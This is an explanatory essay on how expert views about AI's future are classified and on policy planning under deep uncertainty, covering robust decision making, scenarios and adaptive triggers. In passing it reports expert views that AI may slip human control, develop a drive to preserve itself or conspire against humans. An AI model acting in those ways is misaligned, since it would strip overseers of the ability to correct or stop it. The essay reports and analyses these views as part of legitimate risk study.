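For the pairs that did conflict, the models looked for the root of the disagreement, meaning a difference that did not depend on any other. On threats to human existence, 40% of the roots were causal claims, 26% were forecasts and only 11% were value judgements. Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, differed on seven points. These came down to three:

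1. Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace?
2. Could well-behaved AI systems stop rogue ones?
3. Does past experience of fixing dangerous technologies apply to a disaster that allows no second chance?

The results are more reliable at some stages than at others. All three models agreed about whether a pair conflicted in 86% of cases on threats to existence and 73% on relationships, but the two working models found the same conflict in exactly the same place only 55 to 60% of the time. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against AI-written summaries, so this doesn't show that the summaries were faithful to the interviews.

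Truong and colleagues also chose the division into optimists and pessimists before they began, so their study can't show that people really form two groups. Of the 1,047 conclusions that concerned more than one topic, 174 had different labels on different topics, so neither label fits them as a whole. The roboticist Sergey Levine, for instance, said that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from AI being too capable. The models labelled this as optimistic about human survival and pessimistic about reliability.

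### Looking for clusters of experts

Researchers can use a survey to find groups without defining them in advance. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements and looked for answers that tended to go together. Field found two worldviews. In one, AI is a controllable tool, catastrophic risks are overstated, and people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

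The "tool" and "agent" views are groups of beliefs, however, and some experts hold beliefs from both. In the survey, 43% agreed with the "tool" belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed with the "agent" belief that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the respondents agreed with both.

The evidence for the two clusters is also fairly weak. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, where one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The network included only the statements with the strongest correlations, and Field reported no test of whether the same clusters would appear in another sample. About 90% of the people Field contacted did not respond. Roughly ten of those who did were safety researchers, whose answers differed sharply from everyone else's and may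 account for part of the pattern.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. The survey asked respondents how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew it well, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same difference. When Field gave respondents short texts to read, including three warnings about technology, their opinions hardly changed.

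*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, used latent class analysis, a more formal method. It treats each person as a member of one of several hidden classes, each with its own typical answers, and estimates the classes from the data. The researchers tried two to five classes and compared them using measures that reward a close fit but penalise extra classes. This guards against imaginary groups better than inspecting correlations does, although five yes-or-no questions allow only 32 sets of answers.

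The classes also depend on which questions the researchers include. The Swedish analysis used beliefs about unemployment, democracy, living standards, medicine and uncontrollable superintelligence. It left out the question of whether AI would reach human-level performance at every task, because that outcome is neither good nor bad in itself. Two people in the same class could therefore have the same hopes and fears but disagree about whether AI will ever do everything humans can.

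### Three doctrines for eight combinations

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they expect advanced AI to do. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the first country or company with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over the rest. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of superintelligence, which would probably lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the economy or the balance of power.

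This scheme combines at least three questions:

- Will AI soon become far more capable than people?
- Can people keep control of it?
- Will one group get far ahead of everyone else?

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, so three doctrines can't distinguish them all. Someone who expects controllable superintelligence in many hands doesn't clearly fit any of the three. Neither does the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, whose work Sandberg describes. He expects improvements in communication and coordination to turn humanity into a global "superorganism" within a relatively short time. This transformation would be rapid, but it would have no winner and need not involve a rogue AI.

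Even well-known figures are difficult to classify. Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for the dominance doctrine because he wrote that democracies might turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting advantage. They also cite his views on medical progress and job losses for the replacement doctrine. He has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%, which they treat as consistent with the extinction doctrine. They say Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, fits one category fairly cleanly, but in the same section they cite his warning that superintelligent systems might conspire against humans.

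Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts don't fit the doctrines, and recommend the doctrines as a way to think about individual beliefs. That use is reasonable, but a government that counted the experts in each doctrine could count Amodei once, twice or three times.

### Unpredictable, sceptical or both

Someone can think the future is hard to predict and still expect AI to change it greatly, though many people assume otherwise. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), for example, contrasts "transformationalists", who think AI will inevitably have a profound effect on society, with "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will live up to such expectations. The paper traces the split to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame suits a prediction, and what path technology follows. These questions are more informative than the two labels because people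 can combine the answers in different ways.

Narayanan and Kapoor would be hard to place in either camp. They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, but reject a fast takeoff. They deny being sceptics, although their newsletter's former name, *AI Snake Oil*, probably made them look like sceptics. They also deny that "normal" means predictable. They point out that hardly anyone foresaw how attached people would become to AI companions, and that the widespread election manipulation by AI that many people predicted has not happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think the social effects of AI over the next three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if AI stops improving.

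The opposite mistake is to treat a belief in unpredictability as a sign that someone expects a singularity. Yudkowsky and Sandberg both encourage this by listing an event horizon or prediction horizon among the kinds of singularity. Vinge thought that nobody could foresee the world after superhuman intelligence, and expected such intelligence by 2030. Masrani similarly thinks that nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge, but calls the prediction of AGI within fifty years nonsensical.

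### Same conclusion, different reasons

Two people can also reach the same conclusion for unrelated reasons. Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that some of the new readers had found the model disappointing. They thought disappointment was a strange reason to agree with them, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly.

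The essay's new readers expected gradual change, as Narayanan and Kapoor did, but the two groups would react differently to new evidence. Someone who expected slow change because GPT-5 was disappointing should have reconsidered after the mathematical proofs of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the proofs don't affect their argument about the spread of technology. A survey whose only question was how quickly AI will change society would put both groups in the same category.

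Narayanan and Kapoor do make some predictions about capabilities. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. AI systems have since reached parity with superforecasters, which is consistent with the prediction. A clear AI lead on geopolitical questions would refute it.

### A missing school and an outdated date

Some schemes omit a position that people hold. Yudkowsky's has no school for position (b), that people can forecast statistics, limits and conditional outcomes but not details and dates. The strong claim of the accelerating-change school corresponds to position (c), that smooth trends make even dates forecastable. The strong event-horizon claim is a version of position (a), that the future is unforecastable in principle, but it applies only to the period after superhuman intelligence. The omission is understandable,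 since Yudkowsky was classifying views about the Singularity. But anyone who uses his scheme for technological forecasting in general will have no category for Farmer, whose error ranges for technology costs are among the best-tested forecasts in the field.

Labels can also outlast the views they describe. Many people use "AI 2027" as a name for the belief that AGI will arrive in 2027. When the scenario came out, the three authors who later signed the joint statement had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025, these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. All three still considered 2027 plausible but thought a later date more likely. In early 2026, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his forecast for the full automation of programming to an earlier date.

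### Six authors on separate axes

The table separates three questions that these schemes often combine. Its entries describe views held when the sources were written, and some of those views may have changed since.

| Author | Expected pace | Date | What people can forecast | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Smooth acceleration, as one technology replaces another | Singularity in 2045 | Dates, from long trends | Sandberg for the pace, Armstrong and colleagues for the date, Yudkowsky for what people can forecast |
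| Vinge | Faster than any earlier technical revolution | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Its arrival, but not the world beyond it | Vinge's 1993 essay |
| Sornette | Faster than exponential, then an abrupt change of regime | 2052, give or take ten years | Roughly when the regime will change | Johansen and Sornette |
| Farmer | Costs that fall at a steady average rate, with random shocks | None for a takeoff | Ranges for future costs | Farmer and Lafond |
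| Narayanan | Gradual effects, even if capabilities improve quickly | Strong AGI probably not before 2029 | Capabilities better than social effects | AI as Normal Technology, and Asterisk for the date |
| Kokotajlo | Continuous, but much faster once AI automates AI research | Median of 2030 for strong AGI | Probabilities of dates | Asterisk |

The label "complexity researcher" describes Didier Sornette's and Farmer's training better than their expectations. Both are physicists who study complex systems, but their work on technology and growth has little else in common. Sornette looks for the date at which an accelerating trend must break, while Farmer measures how far ordinary trends stray from their average.

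A line from sceptics to believers in a singularity would put Kurzweil and Vinge close together at one end, although they disagree about whether anyone can extrapolate beyond superhuman intelligence. Vinge and Narayanan would be far apart even though both think forecasting is useless beyond some stage. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their own position to that of people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Farmer and Lafond's work contains no forecast of an AI takeoff, so placing Farmer on this line would be a guess.

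Ordering futurists by how much they think people can forecast would solve some of these problems but create others. Kurzweil and Farmer would move closer together, since both extrapolate from past trends in technology. Their forecasts of transistor prices might be very similar. But Farmer attaches an error range that he has tested on past data, while Kurzweil extends his trends to the Singularity.

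Sorting futurists by the dates they predict would be no better. Kurzweil's and Sornette's dates are only seven years apart, but Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue, while Sornette argues that it can't continue past his date.

### When a simple scheme helps

Simple classifications are still useful. Yudkowsky's three schools make it easy to see that extending Moore's law to 2099 contradicts the belief that the world after superhuman AI is completely unpredictable. Readers might miss that contradiction in a long list of separate opinions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defends its three types of view about AGI dates on similar grounds. It presents them as ideal types, allows for people who mix them or change their minds, and uses them to test whether a strategy depends on one view being right.

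Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case for keeping camps separate. They argue that their view and that of AI 2027 rest on different ideas of how technology affects society, so anyone who looks for a middle position risks contradicting themselves. The warning is fair, but they also say in their own guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. Someone could therefore agree with them that AI will spread slowly through the economy, and with AI 2027 that very advanced AI will be hard to control.

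A classification is most useful when it sorts claims that can't both be true. Truong and colleagues tested pairs of conclusions by asking whether one person could consistently hold both, and the same test can be applied to the claims in a classification. "AI research will speed up tenfold within two years of full automation" and "outside bottlenecks will keep the speed-up below threefold" are incompatible, and evidence could favour one over the other. "AI is a normal technology" and "AI will transform the world" are compatible, since electricity was a normal technology that transformed the world.

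In the joint statement, all five authors agreed that when AI automates part of AI research, progress will accelerate, "but not dramatically so". METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which counts as dramatic under the company's own safety policy. But the joint statement gives no figure, so nobody can say whether METR's estimate contradicts it. Narayanan and Kapoor have also said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, but they haven't said how large a speed-up would count. If both groups had named a number in 2025, METR's estimate could have been evidence for one side.

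## Methods for planning without a reliable date

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows whether or when a takeoff will happen. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities of the outcomes. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges for technology costs depend on a long record of similar changes, and no such record exists for AI takeoffs. Complexity researchers and planners therefore recommend other methods, including simulations, scenarios, plans that do tolerably well in many futures, and rules that change as evidence arrives. There is much less evidence that these methods work than that the cost forecasts do.

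### A simulated bar

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many actors who each follow simple rules. Nee (2024) gives a small example in *Non-Linearities and Futures Thinking*. Every week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to a bar, each with a 50% chance of going. If 60 or more turn up, the crowd annoys them, and each person's chance of going the next week falls to 40%.

Charts of attendance with and without the crowding rule look almost the same, but the rule makes very quiet weeks more common. Without the rule, 30 or fewer people turn up about once in 25,000 weeks. With it, the bar is crowded in about 3% of weeks, and the week after a crowded one has a 2.5% chance of attendance that low, or about once in 1,400 weeks (27 years) overall. A bartender who fitted a bell curve to a year of attendance figures would underestimate the risk of such a quiet week almost twentyfold.

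In Nee's own run of 100 weeks, attendance fell to around 30 twice, far more often than the rule would normally produce. A single run can therefore be misleading too, so modellers usually run a simulation many times. A simulation is also informative only if its rule is right, and for a real economy that requires finding out how people and firms behave.

### The UK lockdown forecast

In May 2020, a team that included Farmer used a simulation of industries to forecast how far the UK economy would shrink during the first Covid lockdown. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the model and examines why the forecast did well. The model has 55 industries, each represented by one firm, and a single household. On each simulated day, the firms hire or lay off workers, order supplies, and produce as much as their staff, stocks and orders allow.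 A shock can spread to suppliers, as when a closed restaurant orders less food, or to customers, as when a factory runs out of a part and can't fill their orders.

The results depend heavily on how strictly each industry is assumed to need its supplies. Under the strictest assumption, an industry needs everything it normally buys, in fixed proportions. Steel companies buy restaurant meals for staff and clients, so closing restaurants would stop steel production. Under the loosest assumption, a steelmaker short of iron could make up for it with more restaurant meals. The team instead asked industry analysts which supplies each industry could manage without for two months, and assumed in the model that only shortages of critical supplies would stop production.

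The team forecast that output in the second quarter of 2020 would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The official estimate was 22.1%. The median forecast of other institutions and financial firms was 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was 30%.

This was an impressive result, but there are several reasons not to conclude much from it:

- *Chance.* Someone who picked a number at random between 16.6% and 30% would have had about a 9% chance of coming as close.
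- *Timing.* The team published its forecast on 21 May, when more than half of the quarter was over. The other forecasts also date from May, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but none of them shows that anyone could have foreseen the fall a year earlier.
- *A moving target.* The ONS, the UK's statistics office, soon revised the fall to 21.8%. McLaren (2022), in *Updating our estimates of the pandemic’s effects on the UK’s economy*, reports that fuller data on costs later showed lower activity in the first months of the pandemic than the ONS had first estimated.
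- *Sensitivity to assumptions.* Pichler and colleagues reran the model with 30 combinations of assumptions. Some predicted a fall about 10 percentage points too small, and two predicted one about 30 points too large.

The assumption that worked best did not match UK law. The team used a list of essential industries based on the Italian government's, although the UK ordered far fewer industries to close. Most versions that followed the UK rules literally predicted much too small a fall. Pichler and colleagues think the Italian list worked because many British firms, including carmakers, closed voluntarily, which the team could hardly have counted on.

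Large errors for particular industries partly cancelled out in the total. In the version the team preferred with hindsight, vehicle production fell to 63% of its earlier level and air transport to about 50%. In reality, they fell to just over 20% and 3%.

Results for some other industries are better evidence for the method. Public administration and a group of scientific and professional services both lost very few workers to the lockdown. Public administration's output barely changed, but the scientific group's output fell by about a quarter because its business customers ordered less. The model reproduced this difference using the pattern of who buys from whom. A forecast based only on each industry's own restrictions would have missed it.

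The simulation is hardest to check on the questions that matter most to governments. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2020) compared six ways of reopening the economy and found that reopening only a few industries could reduce total output. The government could follow only one of the six, so at least five of the forecasts could not be tested. The later paper reports a simulation in which repair and installation, less than 0.5% of the economy, loses 80% of its available labour. Under one set of assumptions, total output halves within a month. The same cut to a group of services six times as large reduces output by only 6%. Knowing about such a weak point would be very useful if it also exists outside the model.

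An AI takeoff would be harder to simulate than the lockdown. For the lockdown, researchers had official tables of what each industry buys from every other, and they could assume that production methods stayed the same for a few months. AI companies don't publish comparable data on their research, and the methods would keep changing during a takeoff.

### Choosing the plan that fails least

Robust decision making begins with the available plans and asks what would make each of them fail. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners who use it go through four steps:

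1. They list the plans they could adopt.
2. They run each plan through computer models under thousands of different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each plan does badly.
4. They revise the plans to protect against those conditions, and repeat the process.

One way to compare the plans is by regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. The table shows payoffs for three AI policies, with the regret in brackets. The payoffs are all invented, and higher is better. A slow takeoff here lasts about ten years and a fast one less than a year.

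| Policy (invented payoffs) | No takeoff | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for clearer evidence | 100 (0) | 50 (30) | 0 (70) | 70 |
| Build the capacity to test AI systems and intervene | 90 (10) | 80 (0) | 40 (30) | 30 |
| Restrict large training runs now | 50 (50) | 60 (20) | 70 (0) | 50 |

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of no takeoff and a 10% chance of each of the other two outcomes. Waiting then has the highest average payoff, at 85, compared with 84 for building capacity and 53 for restricting training. But building capacity has the smallest maximum regret. A government that chose it over waiting would give up one point on average and reduce its maximum regret from 70 to 30.

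The table also shows why a precise forecast may be unnecessary. If a slow takeoff is ruled out, building capacity has the highest average payoff whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is between 20% and 57%. Two officials who put that chance at 25% and 50% could therefore agree to build capacity while still disagreeing about the forecast.

However, the choice with the least regret can depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose someone adds a ban on all AI research, with payoffs of 0, 20 and 100. The ban is a poor choice because its largest regret is 100, but it does so well in a fast takeoff that it raises the regret of the other policies there. The largest regret of building capacity rises to 60 while that of restricting training stays at 50, so restricting training now looks best, even though the three original policies have not changed.

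The payoffs matter just as much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's review of April 2026, recommends investments that are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. But the researchers acknowledge that many of these preparations may not be ready in time if AGI arrives within a few years. In the table, such a delay would lower the payoff of building capacity in a fast takeoff. If that payoff fell from 40 to below 20, restricting training would have the smallest maximum regret.

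Water agencies have used robust decision making to plan for droughts whose probabilities are changing with the climate. This shows that the method is practical, but showing that it leads to better results is much harder. People may have to wait decades to see how a reservoir plan turns out, and they never see how the rejected plans would have done. For AI, the models in the second step are also weak, and running them thousands of times doesn't help if they all leave out the same bottleneck.

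### Scenarios and exercises

Planners can also think through a few futures in detail without modelling thousands. Nee gives an example of the mistakes this is meant to prevent. In 1980 the consulting firm McKinsey projected that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000, but there were 109 million. A company would have been better prepared had it also considered what to do if almost everyone wanted a phone, even if it thought this unlikely.

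Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, because the consequences would be so serious. RAND researchers recommend using AGI forecasts in the same way. They suggest giving priority to AI scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, especially those for which nobody has prepared.

A government can't prepare for every serious possibility, so it needs some idea of which ones are likely enough to justify the cost. The researchers acknowledge that people can use the danger of a catastrophe to defend almost any amount of precautionary spending. The harm from excessive caution is also easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that regulation prevented.

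Exercises in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding scenario can uncover hidden assumptions. In a 2024 series, the policies participants recommended varied greatly with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had. This is useful to know before a real crisis, but it doesn't show that participants would make better decisions after the exercise.

A detailed scenario can also make a future seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 11%. RAND's researchers report this objection to scenarios such as AI 2027, along with the reply that spelling out the steps forces critics to identify the ones they find implausible.

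A long chain of steps is more likely to be completed if the earlier steps make the later ones more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of nine later steps has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 50% chance. The exact story in AI 2027 was always very unlikely to come true in every detail, but that is weak evidence about the probability of a takeoff, which could happen in many other ways.

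People don't usually make these adjustments well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that when experts worked through detailed scenarios, they often gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Each scenario made its own outcome seem more likely, and the experts didn't lower the probabilities of the other outcomes to compensate.

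Adding numbers to a scenario doesn't necessarily make it better supported. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (Undheim and Ahmad, 2024) combines five stories about the world in 2075, one of them about runaway AI, with a model of 19 indicators of growth or decline. In the model, the world recovers from even a very severe single catastrophe within 25 years. But if three to five catastrophes happen together and make each other modestly worse, economic decline alone puts humanity on a path to extinction. Whether the model projects recovery or extinction therefore depends on the assumed interaction between catastrophes, and there are few comparable cases in history. Undheim and Ahmad warn that the projections rest on many assumptions.

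### Rules that change with the evidence

A government can adopt rules that it expects to revise instead of choosing one plan now. Kolt and colleagues argue for this approach because problems can spread through connected systems. A power cut can disable the internet connections that a power grid relies on, which causes further cuts. Many products are built on the same few AI models, so a flaw in one model can appear in all the products that use it. Developers also train new models partly on text generated by earlier ones, which can pass on errors and biases and make them worse. The result may be a tail risk, a rare event with very large effects.

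Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, should keep revising the rules, and should sometimes act on incomplete evidence. For example, a regulator might tighten safety standards when interim test results reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final report. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best at the beginning, when people know least about the disease, and may no longer help once the evidence is complete.

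Kolt and colleagues also argue that when a danger spreads, the harm from delay multiplies while the cost of early precautions only adds up. Suppose the damage from a faulty AI system starts at 1 and doubles every month, while precautions cost 1 a month. After six months without precautions the damage is 64, whereas six months of precautions cost 6. If precautions would have kept the damage at 1, they are worthwhile when the chance that the danger is real is above about 10%. The argument lowers the probability needed to justify acting, but regulators still have to judge whether the danger is that likely. It also applies only to dangers that spread in this way, and Kolt and colleagues leave the question of which AI risks do to future work.

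Kolt and colleagues don't recommend laws in which a certain measurement automatically triggers a certain response. They doubt that detailed rules can anticipate every situation, and think that open-ended standards, which leave more to the regulator's judgement, may be better on balance. For instance, the European Union's AI Act doesn't specify what information would lead officials to add a system to its list of high-risk uses, and Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect.

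Flexible rules have their own risks, because a government can loosen them as easily as tighten them. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required some AI developers to report to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

RAND's researchers want governments to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or the automation of more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached the top of benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and none of these events alone led to a dramatic change in policy. This could also be an argument for automatic triggers, since governments often do nothing when they aren't required to act.

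### A trigger that fires too late

A trigger is useful only if it leaves time to respond. Suppose a government needs nine months to confirm a measurement, agree on a response and put it into effect. If the measured ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon recently has, it will be almost six times the trigger level by then. The government could allow for this by setting the trigger at a sixth of the level that worries it.

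But if a takeoff halved the doubling time to 1.8 months, the ability would be 32 times the trigger level after nine months, and the response would come too late. The right trigger level depends on the speed of the takeoff, which nobody can forecast well. A much lower trigger would be safer in a fast takeoff but would cause more false alarms in all other cases.

Confirming the measurement can take months. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's threshold for accelerated research, but Anthropic didn't say it had met the threshold until November. RAND's researchers accept that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, waiting for evidence and then adjusting may not be realistic.

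One proposal is to use different evidence for different decisions. Security measures should respond to what an AI system can do in tests before its release, because a model that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can usually wait until jobs or wages are affected, but the government needs to prepare the programmes beforehand so that they can start quickly, since legislation to expand unemployment insurance and retraining can take years.

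### Can anyone test plans that avoid probabilities?

A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of a takeoff by 2030 can turn out to be badly overconfident, unlike a planner who says only that a takeoff is worth preparing for. Nee writes that futures thinking concerns what would follow from a possible future, not which future is likely. He adds that it couldn't have predicted the 2008 financial crisis but might have alerted an organisation to weaknesses in the financial system, a claim that is easy to make in hindsight and hard to disprove.

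A stated probability of takeoff is hard to test because there would be so few cases to check it against. A plan that doesn't rely on such a number may therefore be easier to defend.

But methods that avoid stating probabilities often still assume them. In the policy table, a government that builds capacity because that option has the smallest maximum regret is acting as if a takeoff were reasonably likely. If the chance of any takeoff were only 1%, waiting would do better on average by more than nine points. The government should at least state what range of probabilities would justify its choice, so that others can debate it.

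Researchers can also test the methods without waiting for a takeoff. Modellers can publish simulated forecasts before many different shocks and count the hits and misses, as Farmer and Lafond did with technology costs. Researchers could give planning teams the same historical data up to some year, randomly assign the teams to plan with or without robust decision making, and compare how well their plans would have done in the years that followed. Scenario writers can publish a set of futures, and others can record how often events fall outside all of them. Very broad scenarios would pass that test too easily, so the writers would also have to state what each one rules out.

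Governments could test their triggers with a drill. Officials would receive a fictional measurement without warning, and observers would time how long they took to agree on a response and put it into effect. If the response took eighteen months instead of the nine in the example above, an ability that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 32 times the trigger level before anyone acted, even if the doubling time stayed constant.
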